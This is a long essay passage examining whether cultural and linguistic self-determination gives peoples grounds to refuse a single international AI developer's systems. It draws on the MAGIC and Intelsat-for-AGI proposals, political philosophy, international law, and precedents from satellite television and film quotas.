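# Cultural and Linguistic Self-Determination as Grounds for Refusing a Single Developer's AI Systems

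## What is the cultural objection to a single AI developer?

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of data to produce text, computer code and other content. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most advanced models, and people in nearly every country use them. Some researchers fear that competition between these developers will end in disaster, and they want one international body to take over the most advanced work while everyone else stops. Those who raise the cultural objection to this plan expect the body's systems to bring particular languages, moral values and political assumptions into every country. They fear that a people without the right to build its own systems would lose part of its control over its own culture.

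A "single developer" here means one organisation with the sole right, in law or in practice, to train the most advanced AI models for the world. Two proposals describe such an organisation in some detail.

### MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the stricter of the two plans in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of computing power and require cloud companies, which rent out computers, to block such runs. They would also withhold specialised AI chips from states that did not join. The research would take place in one high-security facility, or possibly in a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories,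 each with its own scientific direction. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans, would stay lawful for anyone.

The MAGIC proposal predicts that the consortium's first products will be scientific results such as new medicines, and that general-purpose systems will follow only if the consortium judges them safe. A cancer drug carries few assumptions about family or government, so the cultural objection becomes serious only once member states put general-purpose systems into schools, offices and homes.

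The second plan, "Intelsat for AGI", comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, who presents it as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s, and would aim to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit while preventing destructive uses. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with votes in proportion to investment. Other countries, including China, could pay to join. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the technical work. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic) only with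 the project's approval and with checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The draft treaty is temporary, and permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

Both plans are based on safety arguments. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model may become dangerous during training, so inspecting the finished system is too late, and that competition favours unsafe systems. Forethought wants at least a short monopoly so that the developer can slow down or pause once AI starts to speed up its own improvement, hold back the most dangerous uses, and more easily protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

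No such body exists today. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the organization's aims as cooperation and governance. The organization has no mandate to build models for the world. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the United States and China have agreed to talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

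Not everyone who shares the safety worry wants a single developer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders while humanity delays superintelligence. Miotti (2026), one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, now calls in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* for a prohibition that would bind every country. Such a ban would also take away each country's right to build superintelligence, but it would not replace a national superintelligence with a foreign one, so the cultural objection applies to it much less.

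A monopoly could also arise without a treaty. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if the first project to build AGI pulls far ahead of everyone else. That project would have to choose the document that states how its AI should behave, and its governing board would probably have final authority over what the document means. If progress then accelerated sharply enough, the project could become a world government in practice. MacAskill and Hadshar take this possibility seriously but stress how uncertain the speed of progress is. It matters for the cultural objection because a company or a national government could end up in the same position as MAGIC, with even less say for outsiders.

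### How values and languages enter a model

Here, a model carries a value when its answers regularly favour one view of what is good or proper over other views that people hold. This does not require the model to believe anything. Such tendencies have several sources, and an invented case helps to distinguish them: a woman in Tbilisi asks a model, in Georgian, whether she should move her widowed father into a care home.

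Long before anyone asks a model a question, the developer's engineers choose its training data. They collect web pages, books and code, and filter out what they consider worthless, duplicated or harmful. If only a tiny share of what remains is in Georgian, most of what the model can learn about caring for ageing parents, for example, comes from writers elsewhere, many of whom may take care homes for granted.

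A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into units, or tokens, and gives each one a number. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that a token may be a few letters of a word or a few pixels of an image, and that the numbers run from 0 to about 65,000 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A list of that length cannot hold every word of every language. Developers usually fill it with the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so a common English word may need one token where a Georgian word needs several. Since developers commonly charge by the token, the same question can cost more in Georgian.

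In base training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Each token in the data counts roughly equally, so a language that supplies one token in a thousand supplies about a thousandth of the corrections. The tendencies of the resulting base model follow from what people wrote, how often they wrote it and which text the developer kept. Nobody at this stage decides what the model should recommend about care homes.

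Post-training is the later stage of training in which a developer deliberately shapes how a base model behaves, including what it endorses and refuses. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer an answer that opens with the daughter's own needs over one that opens with her duty to her father, they will push the model that way in thousands of similar conversations.

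The developer can guide those ratings with a model specification, or constitution, which states how it wants the model to behave. A specification may settle when the model gives an opinion, which questions it treats as open and whose rights it puts first. It is hard to write one without taking sides. In Forethought's wording, the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI defines "beneficial" AGI partly as AGI that helps to protect individual rights and helps people live longer, happier lives. Many people around the world would agree with that wording, but it leaves out duties to family, faith or nation, which others would have put first. Governments make such choices too. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies that AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values", as Nathan Gardels recounts in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*.

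The last stage is the system prompt, a written instruction that a company or public body places before each conversation. A Georgian ministry could tell the model to answer in Georgian and to bear in mind that several generations often share a house. The instruction does not change the model's weights, so it acts on a model that already has tendencies from every earlier stage.

Culture in this argument includes forms of address, humour, the examples teachers use and a language's words for kinship, as well as moral judgements. *Culture and Acculturation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that industrial and academic work on these models most often reduces culture to moral values, so the usual measurements miss much of what the objection is about.

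### The argument in steps

Mensch told the New York Times in 2024 that AI models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways", as quoted by Gardels. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he repeated the point under oath in 2026. He told the inquiry that AI shapes cultural representations, language and ethics because it generates content, and that without a European alternative France would have to import models along with the choices and biases of others, chiefly the United States and China.

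Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells the European alternative. Nolan (2026) points out in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the company still relies on American technology. Mensch was also talking about dependence on a few foreign companies, which is different from dependence on a treaty body in which France had a vote. Gardels goes further and argues that conceptions of the good life are too diverse to fit one universal model. But he admits that his contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist China is a simplification, and since he wants AI to respect "particularity", he might be satisfied with one model that behaved differently in different places.

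Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI models carry particular values, languages and political assumptions.
2. When a population uses such models widely, some of these pass to the users and to the culture around them.
3. A people has a claim to shape its own culture and language without outside control. This is the claim to cultural self-determination.
4. Under a single developer, a people could not adequately correct the effect described in step 2.
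5. Therefore a people may refuse the single developer's systems.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that experiments can test. They are also matters of degree, since a model that nudges spelling habits gives much weaker grounds for refusal than one that changes what voters believe. Step 3 is a moral claim, and its weight depends on why culture matters and to whom. Mensch's remarks support the first two steps, but he assumes the third.

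Only step 4 is specific to a monopoly. Steps 1 to 3 also apply to the foreign models people already use, but a country dissatisfied with those can now switch to another developer or train a model itself. Defenders of a single developer can answer that a country might correct the common model without a rival, by retraining it on its own texts or winning changes to the specification through its vote. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch of the Shanghai organisation that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Such a seat is a share in governing a technology, which a country could in principle have without its own laboratory. If such remedies work well enough, step 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow.

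### Refusing to use and refusing to stop building

"Refuse" in step 5 can mean that a country declines to use the developer's systems or that it declines to give up its right to build its own. The two are easy to confuse because a government that dislikes foreign AI usually wants both, but they require very different things from the rest of the world.

If Iceland kept the single developer's systems out of its schools and courts, the loss of useful tools would fall almost entirely on Icelanders, and nobody abroad would be any less safe. A fairly modest claim over its own culture is enough to justify that choice, much as a country sets its school curriculum without asking its neighbours. The government would still owe an explanation to Icelanders who want the tools.

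Iceland might insist on its right to train models above the legal limit. If Hausenloy and colleagues are right about the danger, one failed training run could harm people everywhere. It would also be hard to refuse other countries the same exemption, and granting it would end the monopoly. Steps 1 to 4 contain nothing about that harm. To reach the stronger conclusion, the objector must also show that staying away from the systems would not protect the culture. This may well be true, because doing without them could put a country at such a disadvantage that it was not really free to decline, and films, software and textbooks made with them abroad would still enter the country.

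The objector must also show that the remedy requires a model above the limit. Both plans allow smaller models, so Iceland could train a modest Icelandic one under either. Icelanders might not use it, though, if a far more capable foreign system were easily available. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit as training methods improved, which may leave less room for such models. Intelsat for AGI is less rigid because a member could apply for approval to train a larger model, though it would give up the right to do so without permission.

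A country that builds its own AI could also endanger everyone else. If it can build safely, it needs to convince others of that; otherwise, its cultural gain has to be worth a danger that falls mostly on people who do not share in it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country that stays out of the project but trains nothing above the limit keeps its access to trade in AI, while one that exceeds the limit without permission loses it.

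## Why would a culture give a people the right to refuse?

Step 3 of the objection says that a people has a claim to shape its own culture and language without outside control. A defence of this claim must show both why a culture matters to the people who live in it and why those people should decide its future when outsiders may be better informed or more impartial. Will Kymlicka, Avishai Margalit, Joseph Raz and Charles Taylor gave the best-known defences between 1989 and 1995. They were thinking of Quebec, indigenous peoples and stateless nations, so applying their reasoning to foreign technology requires a further argument.

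### Culture as a source of options

Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, starts from individual freedom rather than any value a group has in itself. Looking back, Kymlicka (2016) says he wanted to show that liberals need not treat people as isolated individuals, and that personal autonomy relies on a "cultural context of choice". The full argument, in his books *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), runs roughly as follows.

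1. A free person can choose how to live, and can later question that choice and change it.
2. Such choices require options that the person understands and can see the point of. Becoming a monk or a trade unionist, for example, makes sense only among people who share certain practices and a language for describing them.
3. A "societal culture" supplies these options. In Kymlicka's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it offers meaningful ways of life "across the full range of human activities", from education and religion to work and leisure.
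4. Most people find it very hard to exchange their own culture for another.
5. Secure access to one's own culture is therefore a matter of justice, and a group may need protection when outsiders' decisions threaten it.

Kymlicka acknowledges that some people emigrate happily, but he compares leaving one's culture to taking a vow of poverty, a choice that a state may not expect everyone to make. Because his argument begins with individual choice, he supports protecting a group against outsiders' decisions but generally opposes rules that stop its own members from questioning its traditions.

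Jeremy Waldron disputes the move from step 2 to step 3 in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). He agrees that every option needs a cultural meaning, but denies that one culture has to supply all the meanings. His example is a man of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation, without living wholly inside any one tradition. Waldron concludes that people need cultural materials but not a single intact culture. He also warns that communal loyalties in the real world consist as much of old hatreds of neighbours as of old customs.

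Step 1 also raises a problem for Kymlicka. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, citing Waldron, argues that a person can fully evaluate her values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. If so, a government that shields its citizens from foreign ideas makes them less free in Kymlicka's own sense.

Kymlicka replied that cultural materials become available to people only once they enter a shared vocabulary, embodied in social practices and based on a shared language. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, finds this unconvincing, because two people with very little in common can still improvise a conversation if the situation gives them enough clues. But Kymlicka's reply is stronger for language than for culture in general. If universities and courts in Iceland stopped working in Icelandic, someone who spoke only Icelandic would lose many options, even if she could read many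 foreign novels in translation. Waldron's cosmopolitan also depends on other people to maintain the separate traditions he draws from.

### From belonging to self-government

Kymlicka explains why culture matters but says less about who should judge when it is in danger. Margalit and Raz take up that question in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They first ask which groups could benefit from governing themselves, and describe an "encompassing group". Its members share a culture that covers many important parts of life, and people who grow up in the group absorb that culture. Membership depends on recognition by other members, not on achievement, and it matters to how people see themselves. The group is also too large for all its members to know one another. The Irish are such a group, but people who read fiction or support Tottenham's football club normally are not.

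Margalit and Raz then argue that individuals' well-being depends on their group in two ways. When a culture decays, its members have fewer and less attractive options, much as Kymlicka says. And because people's self-respect depends partly on how others regard their group, contempt for the group harms them too. Self-government is sometimes the best way to prevent these harms, and occasionally the only way.

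This makes self-government a means. Margalit and Raz reject the view that it is valuable in itself as the way people express their group membership in politics. People can take part in public life as members of their group, and fight for its interests, inside a state they share with others. On this argument, a group that prospers and commands respect within a larger political body has little reason to leave it.

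A group may still have the right to decide for itself whether it has such a reason, and its decision binds others even when it is mistaken. Margalit and Raz argue that members are best placed to judge whether their group will suffer without independence, and that there is no international court whose rulings states can rely on. An impartial tribunal would be a "far superior solution", they write, if anyone could enforce its judgments. The right would therefore weaken if international institutions became much stronger, but not merely because a powerful international body existed. A body that was itself the source of the disputed influence could hardly judge it impartially.

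The right comes with conditions:

- The group must form a substantial majority in the territory, and the wish for independence must be overwhelming and lasting, because the decision is hard to undo.
- The group must act for the sake of its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, the mining region that tried to leave the Congo in 1960, could not claim the right in order to keep its uranium for itself.
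- The new state must be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone living there.
- There must be measures to prevent serious damage to the legitimate interests of other countries.

Allen Buchanan, in *Theories of Secession* (1997), thinks this still gives groups too much. He would let a group break away only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as conquest or persistent violations of human rights. If any territorial majority could leave when it liked, states would have a motive to deny their regions the self-rule that makes leaving easier. Margalit and Raz can answer that a group may also suffer from neglect or indifference that nobody can realistically expect to change. Buchanan's worry also applies much less to smaller acts of refusal, such as rejecting a foreign textbook, because they don't break up a state.

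Margalit and Raz explicitly set aside complaints about multinational companies, the World Bank and powerful neighbours, though they think their reasoning is relevant to such complaints.

### Recognition

Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their identities in conversation, and sometimes in conflict, with others. If outsiders constantly show a people a demeaning picture of itself, its members may come to believe it, and may then fail to take opportunities open to them. Taylor therefore counts misrecognition as a real injury, not just bad manners. He traces part of this outlook to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who held that a people, like a person, should be true to itself, and that Germans should not try to become second-rate Frenchmen.

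Taylor supports this causal claim mainly with examples from feminism, race relations and colonial history, and he allows that people may have exaggerated the effect. Someone who uses his argument to oppose a particular foreign influence would need evidence that the influence lowers people's view of themselves.

Taylor's main case is Quebec. Its language laws barred French-speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. Taylor defends the general aim of such laws, which was to ensure that a community of French-speakers would still exist in the future. He goes further than Kymlicka. Kymlicka's reasoning, he says, may justify protecting people who now live in a culture under pressure, but it cannot justify measures to keep that culture alive for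 future generations.

He limits the claim in two ways. First, a government that pursues cultural survival must still respect fundamental liberties such as free speech, freedom of religion and a fair trial. He considers the language of a shop sign a lesser matter, which a government may regulate if it has a strong reason. Second, he denies that any people can demand a verdict that its culture is as good as others, because praise given on demand would be condescending. A people can reasonably expect outsiders to start by presuming that a long-lived culture has something of value, and to study it before they judge.

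### Can people preserve something that keeps changing?

Kwame Anthony Appiah and Jürgen Habermas both oppose Taylor's defence of survival in *Multiculturalism*, the 1994 collection built around his essay. Appiah accepts that some shared goals justify a departure from strict state neutrality, but he does not think that keeping a culture alive indefinitely is one of them, because future generations may want something else. Habermas objects that when governments protect cultures like endangered species, they deprive the cultures of vitality and their members of the freedom to revise or reject what they inherit.

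In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, Scheffler (2009) argues that immigrants and the society they enter inevitably change each other. He denies that either has a general right to stop this change in order to preserve a culture. People can legitimately preserve a tradition by extending it creatively, altering it as they hand it on.

It is also unclear what there is to preserve. Patten points out that no important belief or value is shared by all the members of a culture and by nobody else. If we defined a culture by its beliefs, it would end every time its members changed their minds. Anyone who tried to protect it would also have to choose an official version, siding with some members against others.

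Kymlicka argues that a culture's character can change while its structure survives. Life in Quebec changed dramatically during the Quiet Revolution, a period of rapid modernisation that Patten dates to the 1950s and 1960s, yet few people would say that Quebec's culture disappeared. Patten likes the example but objects that Kymlicka never explains how to recognise a culture's structure. Patten instead proposes that people share a culture when the same formative conditions have shaped them. They can still hold widely different beliefs, as brothers and sisters do.

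On Patten's definition, the aim of preservation is to keep the families, schools, newspapers and other settings in which a people brings up the next generation in its own way. A people can lose these even if its old songs and recipes survive. This aim is compatible with Scheffler's view, because people can extend a tradition creatively only if they have some control over how they pass it on. Scheffler and Appiah give good reasons to reject a right to keep a culture as it is, but much weaker reasons to deny its members the leading part in changing it.

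### A common language and local ones

Language is the part of a culture in which one person's choice most directly affects everyone else's. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs describes the mechanism in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011). When people with different native languages meet, they tend to choose the language whose weakest speaker in the group is more competent than the weakest speaker of any other option. For a Finn, a Greek and a Portuguese, that is usually English. Each such meeting gives people practice in English and a stronger reason to learn it, so the next group is more likely to choose it.

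Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a common language. Without one, he argues, ordinary people cannot debate and organise across borders, and global justice depends on their doing so. But he thinks native English speakers owe something in return. They benefit from other people's effort to learn English without sharing the cost, they have an advantage in many jobs, and their language enjoys higher status than others. To address the difference in status, he would let each language community make its own language the medium of public schooling and politics within a territory. Newcomers would have to learn it. People would use English to communicate between territories, but it would not replace the local languages.

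Robert Phillipson is far more suspicious of how English came to hold this position. *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) describes how the British and American governments promoted English abroad through aid, teacher training and bodies such as the British Council. He also criticises beliefs that were common in English teaching, such as the ideas that the best English teacher is a native speaker and that pupils learn English better if the school rarely uses their own language. As money and training went to English, local languages remained short of textbooks and qualified teachers, and this shortage then seemed to prove that they were unsuitable for schooling.

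Joseph Bisong replied in 1995 that Nigerian parents knew what they were doing when they chose English-medium schools, and that their children went on speaking their other languages. Phillipson's evidence shows that governments deliberately promoted English and had an interest in doing so, but it is much harder to show how far English would have spread without them. Both writers may be partly right, because parents can choose sensibly among schools whose quality depends on other people's decisions.

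### Chosen, drifting and imposed change

This dispute depends on how a change came about. A change is chosen when a people decides on it through a procedure its members accept, as when a parliament, after public debate, allows universities to teach in English. It drifts in when it results from many private decisions and nobody decided on the overall outcome. It is imposed when the person or body responsible answers to nobody in the country and the people there have no practical way to refuse.

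Drift is the hardest to judge, since each person acts freely and all of them may still regret the outcome. Suppose 1,000 families speak a small language, and each can move its child to an English-language school. Doing so gives the family 10 points, but it also weakens the local language slightly, which takes 0.05 points from every family, including that one. Each family therefore gains 9.95 points by moving its child, whatever the others do. If all of them do it, each gains 10 points and loses 50. A law like Quebec's could then leave the parents it restricts better off.

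If the move were instead worth 60 points, every family would be better off even after the language declined, and a law to prevent this would sacrifice living people to a culture, as Appiah and Habermas fear. Only the families can say how much the language is worth to them, which is a good reason to let them vote on such a law.

Imposed change is easier to condemn than chosen change because it denies people both a private decision and a vote. Philosophers in the republican tradition regard being subject to the power to impose such change as a loss of freedom, even when the holder of that power behaves well. But the line between chosen and imposed change can shift. A parliament may freely choose a foreign supplier and discover ten years later that it can no longer leave. A government may also impose on a minority what the majority has chosen.

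### A foreign tutor in the schools

Suppose Slovenia's schools adopt a foreign developer's AI tutor. It speaks good Slovene and explains mathematics better than most textbooks, and every pupil works with it for two hours a day. But its examples usually come from American schools, it describes the national poet France Prešeren as a minor Romantic, and its answers about family and politics lean towards views common in its developer's country. Suppose also that pupils gradually absorb some of this.

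Parliament might have chosen the tutor after a debate and kept the power to end the contract. The tutor might instead have spread without any such decision, as pupils began using it at home, teachers followed and the publishers of Slovene textbooks went out of business. Or Slovenia might have had no real alternative, and the organisation alone decided how the tutor behaved.

On Kymlicka's argument, the foreign examples are not enough to make the tutor wrong, since a pupil who is better at mathematics has more options. It would be wrong if the organisation's decisions made it harder to live a full life in Slovene, for instance by having the tutor teach advanced science only in English. Waldron's argument gives even less reason to object to foreign material, but it does give a reason to worry if pupils everywhere use the same tutor and so meet fewer outlooks.

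Margalit and Raz's argument supports Slovenia most strongly if the tutor is imposed. Slovenes are an encompassing group, schooling is central to their culture, and they are better placed than the organisation to judge whether the tutor harms it. They could remove the tutor even if their judgment was wrong. But to replace it by training a very powerful model of their own, they would also have to meet the condition about damage to other countries.

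Taylor's argument could be grounds for condemning the tutor even if parliament had chosen it, because pupils who learn from it that their literature hardly counts are harmed equally whoever chose it. The tutor's curt treatment of Prešeren is a wrong if it reflects ignorance of Slovene poetry, but an informed critic could rank Slovene patriots' favourite poems lower than they do without wronging them.

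Appiah and Scheffler would object if teachers and pupils could not question or change what the tutor taught, since nobody can creatively extend a tradition that someone else controls. They would not object simply because pupils grew up with different tastes and opinions from their grandparents. Using the tutor in schools is especially serious under Patten's definition, because schools are among the main formative conditions that Slovenes share with each other and not with outsiders.

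Van Parijs would accept a tutor that worked in Slovene and also taught English well, but he would support a Slovenian ban on one that worked only in English. Even if parents were happy with the tutor, Phillipson would ask who paid for it and why no Slovene alternative had received similar support.

Most of these theories therefore support refusal if the tutor is imposed. They disagree if it comes into use gradually, without a public decision. If parliament chose it, the main remaining objection is Taylor's, about what it teaches. Slovenes could usually remedy the wrongs these theories identify if they had the power to correct the tutor and to stop using it. None of the theories requires Slovenes to build the tutor themselves, unless that is the only way to get this power.

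## What do international law and earlier disputes allow?

A government that removed a foreign AI tutor from its schools might have to defend the decision to its trading partners and citizens. It could cite two human rights treaties and a UNESCO convention. It could also point to disputes over satellite television, films and news, in which other governments objected on much the same grounds.

### The two human rights covenants

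In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted one covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. Both open with the same article, under which all peoples have a right of self-determination and "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The wording is close to step 3 of the objection, but lawyers usually read it narrowly. On their reading, the right entitled colonies to independence, but other peoples normally exercise it inside an existing state, through representative government and some control of their own affairs. The Supreme Court of Canada took this view in 1998, when it advised that Quebec had no right under international law to secede unilaterally. No international court has extended the right to ownership of a particular technology.

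The right to self-determination is also hard to enforce. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, will not decide individuals' complaints under Article 1 because the right belongs to peoples.

A government might also invoke the customary rule against intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice included the choice of a cultural system among the matters each state may decide freely. But the court held that intervention is unlawful only when it involves coercion, and it did not consider the American trade embargo on Nicaragua a breach of the rule. By that standard, offering a country a chatbot with foreign values is not unlawful intervention. Even MAGIC's plan to withhold AI chips from states that do not join might not breach the rule.

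Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture and use their language with one another. A Sámi parent in Norway could cite it against her own government if an AI tutor that worked only in Norwegian drove Sámi out of the local school. The Sámi can also cite the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Norway itself could not use Article 27 against a foreign developer, since Norwegian speakers are the majority there.

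The Committee applied this reasoning in 1993 to English-speaking business owners in Quebec who wanted to put up English signs. It found that they were not a minority, because most Canadians speak English. They still won on grounds of free expression, because the Committee did not accept that protecting French required a ban on English signs. Taylor, by contrast, had not counted the language of shop signs among the fundamental liberties.

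The ruling creates a difficulty for any government that wants to stop adults from using a foreign model at home. Article 19 of the same covenant protects everyone's freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict that freedom to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals, but not to protect culture as such. A government can much more easily defend choosing which tutor its public schools use.

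### The UNESCO Convention

UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) deals with this kind of dispute more directly. Member states adopted it by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel voting against and four states abstaining.

Article 6 permits parties to adopt rules that favour their own cultural goods and services, including rules on the language used in them. They may also subsidise artists, support independent producers and maintain public broadcasters. Article 2 forbids them to use the Convention as an excuse for infringing human rights.

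Under Article 20, parties must take the Convention into account when they interpret their other treaties, and they may not subordinate it to them. But nothing in the Convention changes their rights and obligations under those treaties, so a country that has promised in a trade treaty to admit a foreign service cannot withdraw that promise by citing the Convention.

It is also unclear how much of an AI model the Convention covers. It applies to activities, goods and services that embody or convey cultural expressions, whatever technology produces them. A program that composes songs fits that definition far better than an AI tutor that explains algebra, even if the tutor has more influence on how children think.

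The parties have begun to discuss AI but have adopted no binding rules on it. In June 2025 they considered seven legal options, from revised guidelines to an additional protocol, according to IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025). IFCCD, an international federation of artists', producers' and publishers' organisations, campaigns for the protocol. In February 2026 a committee of the parties agreed to recommend a protocol on the digital environment and allowed more time for revising the guidelines (IFCCD, 2026). All the parties must still adopt the protocol at a conference. CDCE (2025), the federation's Canadian member, complained that the timetable then in force put adoption as late as 2029.

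This debate is mostly about artists' livelihoods. IFCCD wants AI companies to ask permission before training on creative works, pay for them and disclose which ones they used. It cites an estimate that 24 per cent of music creators' income will be at risk by 2028. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted unanimously in 2021, is slightly more relevant to the cultural objection because it asks governments to consider how algorithms affect linguistic diversity and people's ability to find local content. It is not binding, and it promotes AI use as much as it warns against it.

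### Satellite television

In the 1960s governments realised that satellites would one day send programmes straight to household dishes, bypassing local stations that governments could license. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would bar any state from broadcasting to another without the receiving state's express consent.

Malanczuk (1984), in *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen*, distinguishes the motives behind this demand. Communist governments and many governments in poorer countries wanted to control what their citizens could learn, but those in poorer countries also feared that a flood of foreign programmes would disrupt societies still forming a national identity. Diplomats' favourite examples were a Spanish bullfight shown in India and a documentary about the European women's movement shown in Saudi Arabia. As the second example suggests, some of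 the people whose culture a government defends may want to change it.

Ecuador's delegate told the General Assembly that freedom of information implies choice, and that people whose only choice is to turn off the television lack that freedom. The United States replied that a consent rule would violate free expression and its own constitution. West Germany took the worry about cultural identity seriously but favoured giving poorer countries equal access to broadcasting technology over restricting programmes.

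On 10 December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted its *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Canada, which had helped draft the text and feared American domination of its own media, abstained because the majority had given up on consensus. Under the principles, broadcasters should respect the "political and cultural integrity of States" as well as everyone's right to information. A state planning a broadcasting service for another country must notify it, consult it if asked, and proceed only on the basis of "agreements and/or arrangements". Malanczuk reads this as requiring consent without using the word, while Price (2010), in *Orbiting Hate?*, holds that the Assembly abandoned explicit consent. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the resolution was not binding and several of the countries best able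 to broadcast had voted against it.

Two other provisions apply to a single developer. When an intergovernmental organisation broadcasts by satellite, it shares responsibility with its member states. Every state has an equal right to broadcast by satellite. The governments that wanted protection from foreign programmes therefore also insisted on their right to make and send their own. MAGIC would take away the equivalent right to make and distribute advanced AI.

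Requiring a country's consent to foreign satellite broadcasts worked poorly in practice. In 1977 the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, divided broadcasting frequencies and satellite positions among countries outside the Americas. According to Malanczuk, Britain told the UN that year that the plan had made it practically impossible to aim a service at a foreign country without its agreement. But in 1991 Star TV of Hong Kong began broadcasting across Asia from an ordinary communications satellite, on frequencies outside the plan. Lee and Wang (1995) report in *Satellite TV in Asia* that within two years it reached 11.1 million households in twelve countries, without needing permission from any of their governments.

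Singapore and Malaysia banned satellite television reception, while Hong Kong and the Philippines allowed it but controlled what cable networks could pass on. China restricted satellite dishes to hotels, embassies and certain workplaces in 1990 and had to issue new rules three years later. By early 1994, about 11 million Chinese households reportedly owned a dish. Taiwan limited imported programmes to 30 per cent of broadcast television and banned liquor advertisements, but viewers could see both on the satellite service Star.

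Local competition changed what people watched more than consent did. Lee and Wang found that governments generally loosened their rules on domestic television in the hope that competition would improve it. Channels for national, regional and emigrant audiences soon followed the first foreign ones, according to *Broadcast Satellites and Television for Asia*. In India, Zee TV broadcast in Hindi from the same satellite as Star, and in 2000 Star switched its main Indian channel to Hindi. Advertisers will pay for programmes in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers but have much less reason to pay for them in a small language.

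A consent rule might work better for AI than for satellite broadcasting. A satellite operator cannot easily see who is watching an unencrypted channel, but a developer that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through an API can refuse requests from a particular country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. Some Italians got around the block by disguising their location, but no school or ministry could have relied on that. If the developer published the weights, anyone could copy them, and a government would have as much trouble keeping the model out as China had with satellite dishes.

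### Films and magazines

French governments have tried to stop American films from taking nearly the whole market, but have never tried to keep them out altogether. In 1946 France agreed with the United States to reserve four weeks in every quarter for French films, and after protests from film-makers it raised this to five. Since 1948 a tax on cinema tickets, including tickets for American films, has helped pay for French films. At least 60 per cent of the films that television channels show must be European, and at least 40 per cent must be French-language films.

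World trade law has allowed screen quotas for cinemas since 1947. The wider "cultural exception" dates from 1993, when France persuaded its European partners to make no commitments on audiovisual services in a new trade agreement, although no article of that agreement exempts culture.

French films have sold roughly 35 to 45 per cent of cinema tickets in France in most years since the mid-2000s, a share that few other European film industries reach at home. Subsidies and quotas probably helped, but France also has a large population and an old film industry. South Korea is a better test because its quota changed. Cinemas there had to show Korean films on 146 days a year. Korean films' share of admissions rose from about 16 per cent in 1993 to about half in 2001 under the same rule, although cinemas had begun to obey it more strictly. In 2006 the government halved the quota during trade talks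 with the United States. The domestic share fell for two years and then recovered to around half. The quota may have kept film-makers in business during the bad years, but the later success also depended on new investment and looser censorship.

Two World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings limit such policies. *Canada – Periodicals* (1997) concerned editions of American magazines that sold Canadian advertising but reprinted mostly American articles. They could undercut Canadian magazines because their publishers had already paid for the articles. Canada banned imports of these editions. When *Sports Illustrated* sent its pages electronically to a Canadian printer, Canada imposed an 80 per cent tax on the advertising. It argued that a magazine written for Canadians was a different product. The judges found that the American editions and Canadian magazines competed for the same readers and advertisers,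 so the tax unlawfully protected Canadian publishers. Canada eventually let foreign magazines sell a limited share of their space to Canadian advertisers and increased subsidies to its own publishers.

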